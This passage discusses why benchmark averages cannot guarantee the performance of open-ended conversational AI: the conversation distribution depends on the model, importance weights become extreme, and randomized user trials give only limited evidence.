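Mukundan and colleagues argue that for open-ended conversation, testing can't establish what the deployment distribution $Q$ is. Writing down a probability distribution over possible conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. A user's next message depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the work at hand, and past conversations don't determine how those will combine. They conclude that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a justified assumption about that process.

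The difficulty becomes clearer if one writes the probability of a whole conversation as a product. Let $x_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's reply and $h_{t-1}$ everything before that turn:

$$Q_f = \prod_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\, f(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The factor $u$ describes the users and $f$ describes the model. Here $Q$ depends on the model, whereas at the retinopathy clinics it was the same whichever model the clinic bought. Logs of conversations with the old version are therefore not a sample of conversations with the new one.

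In principle, the density ratio could correct for this. If users behave the same way with both models, the probabilities of their messages cancel, and the weight for a logged conversation is the product of the ratios between the new and old models' probabilities for each reply. But if the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give each of ten replies, the weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the probabilities of whole paragraphs can differ by far more than a factor of two. With weights that uneven, the effective sample size would be tiny.

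I think the argument is right about guarantees made before release, but a company can still measure how well a new model performs by giving it to a random sample of users and grading a random sample of their conversations. If the sampled conversations are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that product during the weeks of the trial. The result is weak evidence about the following year, when users may have learned to ask for different things. Any failures during the trial also harm the people taking part.

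Mukundan and colleagues accept that a narrower use may have a defensible distribution. For other uses, they recommend testing specific scenarios, limiting claims to match, and stating which tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions those claims cover. For a service that answers questions about a single benefit, a team could collect real enquiries and test whole conversations, including ones where the applicant forgets to mention a second income.
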